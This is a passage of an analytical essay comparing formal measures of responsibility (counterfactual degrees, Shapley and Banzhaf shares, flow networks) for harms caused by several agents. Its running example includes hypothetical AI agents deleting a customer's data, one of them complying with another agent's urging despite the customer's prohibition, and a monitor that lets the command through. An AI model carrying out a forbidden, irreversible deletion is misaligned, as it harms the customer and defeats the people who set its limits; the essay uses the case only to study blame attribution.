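Beckers objects that Braham and van Hees's version of the test cannot handle indirect causes, because their games connect each agent's strategy directly to the outcome. Suppose two assassins shoot, and the first bullet kills the victim, who collapses before the second arrives. The model can distinguish the assassins only if it has a variable for whether each bullet hits. But the first hit guarantees the death by itself, so the first assassin's shot is not a necessary element of any set that leads directly to the death.

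One could link NESS causes in a chain, from the shot to the hit and from the hit to the death. But if the first assassin doesn't shoot, the second bullet hits, so the chain makes the first assassin's failure to shoot a cause of the death. Under Beckers's own test, counterfactual NESS, an act is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. Shooting would also have caused the death along part of the same path, so not shooting is not a cause.

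Beckers also rejects Halpern and Pearl's test, giving the example of a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots only because B did not. Unlike Counterfactual NESS, Halpern's 2015 definition makes A's loading the gun part of a cause of death, although nobody fired that gun.

A further disagreement concerns what the agent should have tried to avoid. In Beckers's example, complicated wiring sets off a bomb if either of two switches is on. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that somebody else will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second. This raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But because of the wiring, it lowers the probability that the assassin's own choice causes the explosion, from 0.6 to 0.4. Under Braham and van Hees's condition, the assassin would therefore not be responsible,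 despite knowingly making the explosion certain.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define degrees of blameworthiness relative to the agent's beliefs and utilities. As Beckers reads them, blameworthiness depends on whether the agent made the outcome more likely. This gives the right answer for the bomb but not for a firing squad whose members are all certain that the others will shoot. None of them makes the death more likely, so nobody counts as responsible, which is an example of a responsibility void.

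Beckers combines the two conditions. An agent whose act caused the outcome is responsible if it believed that some alternative

- would have made the outcome less likely, or
- would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The degree of responsibility adds the two effects, comparing the act with the best alternative:

d = increase in the probability of the outcome + α × increase in the probability of causing it

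The second term counts only if it is positive, and α sets its relative importance. With the same invented probability of 0.8 that the executor would check, the operator's results are:

| The operator expected the report to be | Chockler and Halpern: blame | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: increase in probability | Beckers: degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2α |
| Accurate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2α |

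The top row shows why the second condition is needed. Without it, an operator who expects the retriever to fail could write any goal and not be responsible for the result.

For AI systems, Beckers assumes that an agent controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. This avoids the debate about free will, but the definition still depends on the agent's probabilities. Language-model agents do not normally log these, so an investigator would have to estimate them or use what the agent should have expected instead.

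### Agents who act in turn

The accounts so far mostly treat each agent as acting once. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) covers agents that act over several steps and each see only part of the situation. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does given the information it has.

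Under a counterfactual test, an agent can reduce its degree of responsibility by having a worse policy. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so at the first. If the assassin's policy was to use only the first chance, blocking that attempt would have prevented the death, so the degree is 1. If the policy was also to poison the water at the second chance unless it was already poisoned, preventing the death would have required blocking both attempts. The degree then falls to 1/2, although the assassin did the same thing and was more determined to kill.

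This result depends on which acts are counted. Triantafyllou and colleagues count every other act that has to be held fixed, whereas Chockler and Halpern's 2004 definition counts only acts that have to change. The assassin did not use the second chance, so keeping it unused is not a change, and the degree under the 2004 definition stays at 1. But that definition has a similar weakness. If the assassin poisons the water twice, each dose is decisive only if the other is removed, so each has degree 1/2.

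The remedy is to leave an agent's own acts out of the changes that reduce its responsibility. Each cause, paired with a set of accompanying changes under which it is decisive, gives a fraction m/k, where m is the number of the agent's acts in the cause and k is the number of all acts in the cause plus the number of other agents' acts among the accompanying changes. The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average of these fractions. In the poisoning case, that degree is 1 under either policy.

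Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water. Under the new definition, the bodyguard's choice is not a cause, because changing the assassin's act alone would have prevented the death.

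It also treats an act as part of a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it in the hypothetical situation. Otherwise, the act is one of the accompanying changes. For instance, the assassin's decision not to add a second dose is an accompanying change because it depended on the water already being poisoned.

The experiments used a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two agents and two opponents bid cards for prizes. For each deck size from four to eight, Triantafyllou and colleagues analysed 50 games that the agents failed to win. With six cards, the agents made 12 choices per game. In most of these games, Halpern's definition wrongly counted at least two of the choices as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. Correcting these errors changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest combined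 change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the attribution method.

Those figures show that the choice of definition matters, but not that the new degrees are fairer, because the errors are violations of properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed themselves. The tests also assumed full knowledge of the agents' policies and of every chance event. Even then, the search for causes was exhaustive and covered only small sets of actions.

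### What the numbers depend on

The choice of variables can change degrees of responsibility even if everyone agrees on what happened. In the 11–0 election, Chockler and Halpern show that treating ten of the voters as a single variable raises the remaining voter's degree from 1/6 to 1/2, because one change to that variable can switch five votes.

The deletion has the same problem. Suppose the executor deleted the data as soon as it read the retriever's report, but would have obeyed the planner's instruction a second later. The equation for L is still correct and gives the retriever, the planner and the operator 1/2 each. If an investigator adds variables that record which message triggered the deletion, the case becomes like Suzy and Billy's. The retriever's degree rises to 1, and the planner's and the operator's fall to 0.

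Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model better represents the world, much as lawyers already do in court. This defence is reasonable if both sides can propose models, but weaker if the company that built the agents also decided what they log, and so which variables anyone can use in a model.

Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and allow only changes that lead to situations at least as normal as the real one. This fixes many odd results, but Halpern acknowledges that it gives the modeller even more freedom. By choosing a suitable ranking, the modeller can deny that any given act was a cause.

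The degree also ignores the size of each contribution. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give both people degree 1/2, but by their own definition both should have degree 1, since the porch would have held if either load had been missing. The example works if the porch can hold only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then collapse it, so both people have degree 1/2, and Chockler and Halpern's proposed weighted version gives 0.9 and 0.1. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues more generally, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, that leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter for moral evaluation.

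The smallest number of changes also does not measure how many ways an agent could have mattered. In the deletion, the retriever and the planner both have degree 1/2, but across the eight combinations of what the other three agents could have done, the retriever's report is decisive in three and the planner's instruction in only one. Triantafyllou and colleagues' weighted average partly accounts for this difference. In one drawn game, the first agent could have changed its opening card in two ways that would have won the game for its team, and the second agent in three. Counting these alternatives separately moved responsibility towards the second agent.

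Halpern proposed counting the changes that make an act decisive, but had not worked out the consequences. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and can split them, another controls three, and all eleven go to the same candidate. The second voter is decisive for three of the eight possible changes to the first voter's split, so the second voter's degree of responsibility would be 3/8 instead of 1/2. The count would still not distinguish a lone voter who decides an election 1–0 from one of the hundred who win it 100–99, since each of them is decisive without any change. Chockler and Halpern reported that Halpern was working on a definition based on the Shapley value to separate those two cases.

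## Shares from what groups of agents could have prevented

The degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make an agent decisive. Group-based methods instead consider every group of agents. An investigator first works out which groups could have prevented the outcome, or which groups' faults were enough to guarantee it. A power index, usually the Shapley value, then turns these yes-or-no answers into individual shares by measuring how often adding an agent to a group changes the answer.

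### The deletion in 24 orders

In the deletion, a group's faults are enough for the loss if the group contains the executor (E) and the retriever (R), or the executor, the operator (O) and the planner (P). Suppose the agents commit their faults one at a time. The pivotal agent is the one whose fault completes a sufficient set. Four agents can act in 4! = 24 orders:

| Pivotal agent | When it is pivotal | Orders | Share of the loss |
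|---|---|---|---|
| Executor (E) | Last (6 orders), third (6), or second after R (2) | 14 | 58.3 |
| Retriever (R) | Second after E (2), or third after E and either P or O (4) | 6 | 25 |
| Planner (P) | Third, after E and O | 2 | 8.3 |
| Operator (O) | Third, after E and P | 2 | 8.3 |

The Shapley shares are 7/12 for the executor, 3/12 for the retriever, and 1/12 each for the planner and the remaining agent. The retriever and the planner both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but the retriever's Shapley share is three times the planner's. This is because the retriever's false report and the executor's fault were enough to cause the loss, while the planner's instruction could cause it only in combination with two other faults.

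The shares are the same if we calculate them from which groups could have prevented the loss while everyone else's faults stayed in place. These are the groups that contain E, or R together with P or O. The shares match because, if we reverse any of the 24 orders and correct the faults one by one, the first correction that prevents the loss is always the pivotal agent's.

Another power index, the Banzhaf value, gives equal weight to every group instead of every order. For each agent, the other three can form eight groups. Adding E turns a group that could not have prevented the loss into one that could in five cases, adding R does so in three, and adding P or O does so in one each. The resulting shares are 62.5, 37.5, 12.5 and 12.5, which total 125 for a loss of 100.

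### What a group could do and what it knew

Saying that a group "could have prevented" something is ambiguous if its members did not know what the others would do. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, represent events as a game tree and distinguish three tests:

- **Forward responsibility:** before anyone acts, the group has a plan that avoids the outcome whatever the others do.
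- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in what actually happened, the group could still have guaranteed a different outcome, given what it knew.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** a different plan would have avoided the outcome given the others' actual strategies, even if the group had no way of knowing this.

Only the smallest groups that pass a test count as responsible, and members of a group pool their knowledge. The Shapley value then divides responsibility among the individuals.

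Baier and colleagues illustrate the tests with a coin game in which the bad outcome is a mismatch. The first player chooses between two modes. In mode A, the second and third players each pick a side without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, the third player sees the result of a coin toss before picking a side.

| Test | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
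| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In mode B, the third player saw the coin and could have matched it. In mode A, no player acting alone could have been sure of avoiding a mismatch. The causal row is based on the assumption that the third player would have matched the coin in mode B, so with hindsight each player could have prevented the mismatch by choosing differently.

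Baier and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting forward and backward responsibility. A group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends badly, and no smaller group does. The theorem assumes players remember their own earlier choices and what they knew at the time.

The causal test considers how agents would have reacted. In one example, the first guard loads a gun, the second declines to fire it, and the third shoots the prisoner with another gun. If the third guard would have fired anyway, he bears all the causal responsibility. If he fired only because the first guard had loaded the gun, he and the first guard each bear half.

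The strategic test can assign responsibility to someone who behaved well. Suppose four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims. Each can help one victim, but only the first and third do. Baier and colleagues assign all the strategic responsibility to the fourth, who knew that one more helper would be enough. But their definition also makes the second and third jointly responsible, because once the first had helped, they could have guaranteed that every victim got help. The correct shares are therefore 2/3 for the fourth bystander and 1/6 each for the second and third, even though the third helped. The causal test gives the third no share. If nobody would have reacted to anyone else, the second and fourth bear half each.

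For Suzy and Billy's rocks, the causal test gives each thrower half the responsibility. Baier and colleagues object to Halpern and Pearl's verdict that only Suzy is responsible, because that verdict holds fixed that Billy's rock missed, which nobody decided. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot at the same moment without knowing about each other. Physics determines which bullet arrives first, and they would hold both assassins responsible. I find the comparison persuasive about who is to blame, but not about who broke the bottle.

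### The case against counting the fewest changes

Baier and colleagues criticise Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for considering only the smallest group in which an agent matters. Adapted to their forward test, the measure gives all three coin players 1/2, because each belongs to a responsible pair. This ignores that the third player belongs to both pairs and so depends less on any particular partner. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, add that an agent that matters in only one small group can get a higher degree than one that matters in hundreds of slightly larger groups.

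The objection is sound, but the Shapley value, unlike the degree of responsibility, does not reflect how close the outcome was. Suppose a candidate wins an election with 100 votes. Under the causal test, each of the 100 voters bears 1/100 of the responsibility, whether the other side had 99 votes or none. Yet any one of them could have changed the result of the close election, while changing the landslide would have taken about fifty. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that the degree allows comparisons between different situations, whereas their own value only compares agents within one.

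The voting example in Baier and colleagues' 2021 paper contains an error. In a vote lost 4 to 7, any two of the seven winning voters could have changed the result by switching. The paper gives each of the seven a share of 1/4, but the shares must sum to 1, so each should be 1/7.

### Responsibility for a single run

Engineers use model checkers to find out whether a system can reach a forbidden state. If it can, the model checker produces a counterexample, a run that ends in that state. The counterexample does not show which steps in the run mattered. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues (2024) use group-based shares to identify those steps.

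Their introductory example is a railway with three switches. The first switch sends a train to either the second or the third, and each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. The train goes through the first and second switches and crashes. To test a group of switches, the method allows any setting for the switches in the group, while every other switch on the train's actual route keeps the setting it had.

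The third switch was not on the route, so there is no record of what it would have done. The optimistic reading assumes that switches off the route would have helped to avoid the crash, and the pessimistic reading assumes that they would have helped to cause it. The forward row ignores the crash and considers only what each switch could do:

| Reading | First switch | Second switch | Third switch |
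|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Backward, pessimistic | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Backward, optimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Baier and colleagues defend the third switch's pessimistic share of 1/6 by pointing out that the first switch could have avoided the crash only with the third's help. The share makes sense if the aim is to find which parts of the railway the train's safety depended on, but it makes less sense as a measure of blame, because the train never reached the third switch.

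The optimistic reading assigns responsibility only to states that the run visited. For the requirement that a system never reach a forbidden state, it also gives every responsible state the same share, because each could have avoided the failure alone. In effect, it lists the states where a different choice would have been enough to avoid the failure.

An agent usually makes decisions at many points in a run, so these shares have to be turned into shares for agents. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) does this by treating all the states an agent controls as one player. In the paper's train station example, Alice and Bob control two switches each and Charlie controls three. Alice can keep trains off a closed platform by herself, while Bob and Charlie can do so only together. Alice's forward share is therefore 2/3, and Bob and Charlie have 1/6 each.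 The same method can treat a program's modules or individual actions as players, which helps locate a fault in the code.

A group's share is not generally the sum of its members' shares, as the 2025 paper warns, so how an investigator groups agents can change who is held responsible. Suppose one company supplied the deletion's executor and retriever, and another supplied the planner and employed the operator. The individual shares add up to 83.3 for the first company and 16.7 for the second. If each company counts as a single player, the first bears all 100, because its two agents' faults were enough to cause the loss and the second company's were not. The second company would therefore want companies treated as players, while the first would want agents treated separately.

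### When chance plays a part

At Mu and Najib's snowy junction, the cars might crash even if both brake, so no group can guarantee safe passage. The forward and strategic tests assign responsibility only when a group could have prevented the crash with certainty. The result is a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for a crash even though driving on raised its probability from 0.12 to 1.

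Mu and Najib start from a version of the NESS test, which checks whether some group's strategies guarantee the outcome only if the agent is included. To get a degree of responsibility, they replace the guarantee with the lowest probability to which everyone outside the group could reduce the outcome, and then apply the Shapley value. This produced the two cars' shares of 0.64 and 0.24. If both cars brake and crash anyway, each has a degree of 0.

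Under this definition, a car with better brakes can bear more responsibility. If the second car could always stop, its degree of responsibility would rise from 0.24 to 0.6 and the first car's would fall to 0.4. It is reasonable to expect more from a driver who can do more. But an owner could also reduce the car's degree by neglecting its brakes, unless the model includes maintenance as an earlier decision.

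The degrees of responsibility depend on the agents' strategies, not on what happened afterwards. A driver who brakes only half the time has the same degree whether or not a crash happens on a given day. This works for assessing how an agent behaves, but a victim's claim must also link the risk to the actual harm.

An agent's degree can fall when the outcome becomes broader, even if the broader outcome is avoidable, contrary to what Mu and Najib state. Suppose two agents each change a file that both should have left alone. The first agent's degree is 1 for the outcome "the first agent changed the file", but 1/2 for "somebody changed the file". Mu and Najib's proof relies on comparing the groups' values, but the Shapley value depends on the differences between those values. The degrees do sum to the avoidable risk, interchangeable agents do have equal degrees, and an agent that makes no difference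 does have a degree of zero.

The second half of their paper asks how agents would behave if they cared about their degree. Each agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ sets how much responsibility matters to it. Mu and Najib look for Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The numbers in their worked equilibrium do not follow from their definition, but a simpler version shows how the trade-off works. Braking always gives a degree of 0, and driving on gives the following:

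| | If the other car brakes | If the other car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First car drives on | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Second car drives on | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Suppose driving on is worth 1 to each car, and each cares about a crash only through its own degree of responsibility. If λ is below about 1.56, both drive on. If λ is between 1.56 and 12.5, only the first car, which is better equipped, brakes, and the crash probability is 0.2. Both brake only if λ is above 12.5, because the second car's braking would achieve little.

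Heitzig and Hiller also measure responsibility in units of probability, but they distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. At the junction, the chance of skidding is a known risk, but a driver may have no basis for assigning a probability to what the other driver will do. By driving on, the first car adds 0.48 or 0.8 to the risk, depending on what the other driver does, so a risk-based measure needs a rule for choosing between these figures, such as always taking the worse case. If both cars drive on, the increases they actually cause are 0.8 and 0.4, which sum to more than 1. Heitzig and Hiller tested several measures on social choice problems and found that none was clearly best.

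Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, which builds on work they first released in 2024, measure each agent separately instead of dividing a total. They distinguish three ways of being responsible:

- **Active:** the others could not have prevented the outcome, but the agent could have.
- **Passive:** the agent could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while the others' actions stayed the same.
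- **Contributive:** the agent belonged to a group that brought about the outcome and could not have done so without it.

For each of these, they compare the possible histories in which the relevant condition holds with those in which it does not. They can count the histories, add up their probabilities, or use entropy, which measures how fast the number of histories grows over time.

They added entropy because probabilities can be the same over long periods for tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each round. A strict task requires success in every round, and a lenient one requires it at least once in every hundred rounds. If the system runs forever, the probability of never failing is 0 for both tasks. Entropy distinguishes them because only one history satisfies the strict task, however many rounds there are, while the number that satisfy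 the lenient task almost doubles with each round.

Mu and Oren found that their measures gave clearly different results in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose players cooperated with probability 0.75. They take this as evidence that the measures are important, but it does not show which one best represents responsibility. Entropy seems best suited to judging how hard a standing duty was to meet. It is of little use for a single event such as the deletion, where there is no long run to measure.

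### When acting worse reduces the share

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic's *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several ways to divide blame among agents that work towards a common goal over many steps. The total blame is the difference between the best the team could have achieved and what it did achieve. A group's value is how much the team would have gained if that group had chosen its best policy and all other agents had behaved as they actually did.

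The Shapley value can reward an agent for making things worse. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe plan, which earns the team 20 whatever the agent's partner does, and an ambitious plan, which earns 100 if the partner is careful and 10 if the partner is careless. The partner is careless.

| The agent's choice | Team's result | Shortfall | Agent's blame | Partner's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
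| Safe plan | 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Ambitious plan | 10 | 90 | 5 | 85 |

The safe plan was the better response to a careless partner, but it gives the agent eight times as much blame as the ambitious plan does. Under the safe plan, the team could have reached 100 only if both agents had acted differently, so they split the blame for the shortfall. Under the ambitious plan, the partner alone could have raised the result to 100, so it bears nearly all the blame.

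This conflict is hard to avoid. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that, for cooperative games in general, the Shapley value is the only rule that distributes exactly the total, treats interchangeable agents alike and never lowers an agent's share when its marginal contributions rise. A rule that also never reduces an agent's blame for performing worse must therefore violate one of these requirements.

Triantafyllou and colleagues find that the Banzhaf value can assign too much blame, as it does in the deletion, where the shares total 125. Their own method avoids both problems by leaving part of the shortfall unassigned. This compromise is reasonable for training or evaluating agents, but it would leave a victim without full compensation.

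They also consider investigators who do not know exactly what policies the agents followed. Their principle of Blackstone consistency, named after the English jurist, is that an agent should not bear more blame under this uncertainty than it would if the investigator knew the policies. One way to satisfy it is to assign each agent the lowest share of blame consistent with the evidence.

Suppose we cannot tell from the deletion's logs whether the retriever's report was false. If it was accurate, the executor, planner and operator each have a share of 33.3. If it was false, the original shares apply. Taking the lower figure for each agent gives the executor 33.3, the planner and operator 8.3 each, and the retriever nothing. No agent is then assigned more than its correct share, but half of the loss is unassigned. Averaging the two possibilities would assign the full 100, but the retriever would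 get 12.5 even if its report was accurate.

### The cost of checking every group

Computing an exact Shapley value may require checking every group of agents, and each additional agent doubles the number of groups. Four agents form 16 groups, counting the empty one, 20 form about a million, and 40 form more than a trillion. Checking a single group is usually quick. Baier and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that the time for any of their three tests grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree.

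For single runs, the difficulty depends on the reading and on what the system was supposed to do. The 2025 paper extends the analysis to systems that should eventually reach a goal, or keep returning to one for ever:

| Requirement | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach a forbidden state | Efficient | Hard |
| Eventually reach a goal | Efficient | Hard |
| Keep returning to a goal | Efficient to find who is responsible; no efficient method known for the shares | Hard |

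"Hard" here means that even deciding whether a given state has any responsibility is NP-complete. An efficient method for deciding this could also be used to solve many other problems that have no known efficient method. Forward responsibility is hard in the same sense.

Estimating the shares is much easier than computing them exactly. One can draw random orders of the agents and estimate each agent's share as the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal. With 10,000 orders, the standard error of a share is at most half a percentage point, regardless of the number of agents. The 2024 method for single runs also uses random sampling for large systems.

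Another approach is to first find the agents that matter. An agent that never makes a difference has a Shapley value of 0, and removing it leaves everyone else's share unchanged. The 2025 paper's algorithm therefore starts with large blocks of states and splits only those that affect the outcome. In a model with 999,002 states, only one of which was responsible, the algorithm took 1.73 seconds, while the direct method had not finished after a minute.

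The algorithm helps less when many states share responsibility. In a model where all 22 players were responsible, it was slightly slower than checking every group directly. But the number of responsible players does not reliably predict the running time. The algorithm took about a second on a model with 38 players, 20 of them responsible, but ran out of time on two stress tests with 39 players, 21 of them responsible.

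## Where flow and counterfactual measures disagree

For the deletion of the customer's data, the three main methods give these results:

| Agent | Flow shares (γ = 0.5) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor (E) | 50 | 1 | 58.3 |
| Retriever (R) | 20 | 1/2 | 25 |
| Planner (P) | 15 | 1/2 | 8.3 |
| Operator (O) | 15 | 1/2 | 8.3 |

All three measures assign the executor the largest share, but they disagree about the two routes to the loss. Under the flow measure, the planner and operator together bear 30 and the retriever bears 20. Under the Shapley value, the planner and operator bear 16.7 and the retriever bears 25. If one company ran the planner and employed the operator, and another supplied the retriever, the choice of method would decide which company bore more.

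The flow and Shapley columns rank the agents in the same order, but only because of the choice of γ. The retriever's flow share exceeds both the planner's and the operator's only if γ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

A flow theorist could make the two columns identical by choosing different weights. If the executor passed 2/7 of its outgoing responsibility back to itself, 3/7 to the retriever and 2/7 to the planner, the flow shares would be 58.3, 25, 8.3 and 8.3. For any division in which the executor bears at least 50, there is a network that produces it at γ = 0.5. Such a match is no evidence that the network is right, because the analyst had to know the desired answer before choosing the weights.

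### When every fault is needed

Suppose the storage system had an extra safeguard, so that the loss occurred only if all four agents were at fault:

L = E and R and P and O

Correcting any one fault would now have saved the data, so every agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley shares are 25 each, because the last agent to join is always pivotal and each agent is last in a quarter of the orders. The flow shares are still 50, 20, 15 and 15, because the influence matrix does not record how faults combine.

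One defense of this result is that the operator wrote the same careless goal in both versions and had no control over the safeguard. Similarly, Heitzig and Hiller argue that luck should not reduce an agent's responsibility. If someone shoots at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded, Heitzig and Hiller would hold the shooter fully responsible in either case. But they reach this verdict by considering what the shot might have done, which requires a model of how the act and the circumstances combine, and the flow measure has no such model. An engineer who saw only the shares it assigns would not learn that, with the safeguard in place, a more careful goal would have been enough to prevent the loss.

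The executor always bears at least 50 at γ = 0.5, so redrawing the arrows cannot produce equal shares here. An analyst could instead treat the loss as a joint product and give each agent a direct impact of 25. After these amounts are passed along the original network, the executor bears 12.5, the planner 16.25, the retriever 30 and the operator 41.25. The operator bears more than three times as much as the executor because its fault counts both as a direct contribution and as an influence on the planner.

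### A monitor that could have vetoed the command

Now return to the original deletion and add a monitor (M), which saw the command before it ran and could have vetoed it, but let it through. The monitor gave no instructions and supplied no information, so it has no direct impact and no arrow leads to it. The equation becomes

L = E and M and (R or (O and P))

where M = 1 if the monitor failed to use its veto.

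| Agent | Flow, no arrow to M | Flow, half of E's outgoing responsibility to M | Degree | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor (E) | 50 | 50 | 1 | 38.3 |
| Monitor (M) | 0 | 25 | 1 | 38.3 |
| Retriever (R) | 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 13.3 |
| Planner (P) | 15 | 7.5 | 1/2 | 5 |
| Operator (O) | 15 | 7.5 | 1/2 | 5 |

The counterfactual measures treat the monitor and the executor alike, since either one alone could have prevented the loss. The flow measure assigns no responsibility to the monitor unless the analyst adds an arrow from the executor to the monitor, perhaps because the executor acted with the monitor's permission. The second column shows the result if half of what the executor passes on goes to the monitor.

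This repair is sensible if the monitor's job was to check commands. But the new arrow represents a power to prevent the loss, so the analyst has to answer a counterfactual question before drawing it. The analyst also has to decide who had a duty to intervene, because otherwise an engineer who happened to be near enough to unplug the server would need an arrow too.

Adding the monitor also halves the shares of the retriever, planner and operator, although none of them did anything differently. The Shapley value has the same problem, as the retriever's share falls from 25 to 13.3. The three agents' degrees of responsibility stay at 1/2, because degrees do not have to sum to a fixed total.

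### A backup that came too late

Suppose instead that a second executor, B, had received the same messages as the first, also failed to check them, and sent the same command a second later, when there was nothing left to delete. The flow measure assigns B no responsibility and leaves the other shares unchanged, which fits the ordinary view that the first executor wiped the data.

The Shapley value gives a stranger result, assigning 20 to each executor, 36.7 to the retriever, and 11.7 each to the planner and operator. This is because either executor's fault is now enough for the loss when combined with the retriever's fault, or with the planner's and operator's together. The first executor's share falls from 58.3 to 20 because of a command that had no effect, and the retriever bears nearly twice as much as the agent that deleted the data. Each executor's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if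 the causal model records only who sent a command, but the degrees are 1 and 0 if it also records which command deleted the data.

Here the flow measure works well for identifying who deleted the data, but less well for judging conduct, since the second executor made the same mistake and escapes responsibility only because it was slower. In a more serious example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If X did not influence Y, a flow measure assigns all responsibility for the death to Y. Parfit concludes that X and Y both act wrongly because together they harm the man, who would have lived if both had acted differently.

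A flow theorist can reply that X is guilty of attempted murder, which is separate from being responsible for the death. This is reasonable, but alongside the flow measure we then need another way to judge harmful acts that happened to have no effect.

Parfit's next case is harder to answer. Y now knows about the poison, and can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks that Y ought to do it and that X is the real murderer. An arrow from Y to X would represent X's influence on Y's decision, but Y would still bear at least half the responsibility at γ = 0.5.

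The analyst could excuse Y by setting Y's direct impact close to zero, because Y took only a few painful minutes from the man's life, but direct impact would then depend on what would have happened otherwise. By the same reasoning, the first executor's direct impact would be almost zero, since the second executor would have wiped the data a second later. That would leave hardly any responsibility to pass along the network, even though the customer lost everything.

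### An agent that was free to refuse

In the original deletion, the executor acted on bad information. Suppose instead that the planner told the executor that the customer had forbidden the deletion, but urged it to go ahead anyway. The executor could have refused but complied, and it would not have deleted the data without being urged. Nobody had influenced the planner. If the executor passes responsibility only to the planner, each bears 50. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, since either could have prevented the loss, and the Shapley shares are 50 each.

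All these numbers would be the same if the planner had deceived the executor. Yet a deceived agent has an excuse that a willing wrongdoer lacks, and on some views, someone who encourages a wrong bears no responsibility for it if the wrongdoer chose it freely.

In STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", both agents can be responsible. An agent sees to an outcome if its choice guarantees the outcome and another available choice would not have guaranteed it. Logicians have used this idea to define responsibility for influence, which an agent bears if it causes another agent to commit a violation. The definition resembles the legal treatment of accomplices. The executor is responsible for the forbidden deletion, and the planner is responsible for getting the executor to perform it.

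Saying that the planner guaranteed a free choice may seem contradictory. One solution is to require only that the planner created a situation in which the executor, choosing rationally by its own preferences, would go ahead with the deletion, even though it could have refused. This definition does not allow for degrees, so it does not cover urging that merely made the deletion more likely, and it provides no way to divide a loss.

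In the flow measure, an arrow from the executor to itself can represent its free choice. With a weight of 0.5 on that arrow, the planner's share falls from 50 to 33.3, and with a weight of 0.9 it falls to 9.1. The disadvantage is that the planner's share shrinks as the executor's choice becomes freer, even though the planner did the same thing. *How to be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* argues against this trade-off, on the grounds that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another's wrongful act, and thereby causes it, can be fully blameworthy for it without being the only one to blame. This does not require threats, deception or the authority to give orders.

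### Should the shares sum to the total?

The main argument for the sum-to-total property is practical. If four agents each owed the customer 100 for the deletion, the customer could collect 400 for a loss of 100. If the shares summed to less than 100, the customer could not recover the full loss. A fixed total also means that anyone who wants a smaller share has to explain whose share should be larger.

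The philosopher Robert Nozick rejects the idea that each act carries a fixed total of responsibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considers the view that someone who persuades another person to do wrong is not responsible for the result. In his reconstruction, this view measures the total by the punishment for the act, so if the person who acted deserves the full punishment, none is left for the persuader. Nozick replies that responsibility is not "a bucket" that empties as one hands it out. If two people murder a third together, each may receive the same sentence as a lone murderer.

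The example shows that punishment need not have a fixed total, but it does not settle what each person deserves. Nozick claims only to have removed a major support for excusing the persuader. He treats compensation differently, writing a few pages later that it would be unjust for several people each to exact full compensation from the same offender. One can therefore accept his argument about blame and still want the payments for the deletion to sum to 100.

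Parfit also objects to dividing up a total, but his reason is that the shares can lead people to make bad decisions. In his First Rescue Mission, four people standing on a platform can lift out a hundred trapped miners. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. In the Second Rescue Mission, saving a hundred people takes all four of the people available, but one of the four could instead save fifty others elsewhere.

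| | Lives this person could save elsewhere | Equal share of the hundred lives | Extra lives saved by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Rescue Mission | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Second Rescue Mission | 50 | 25 | 100 |

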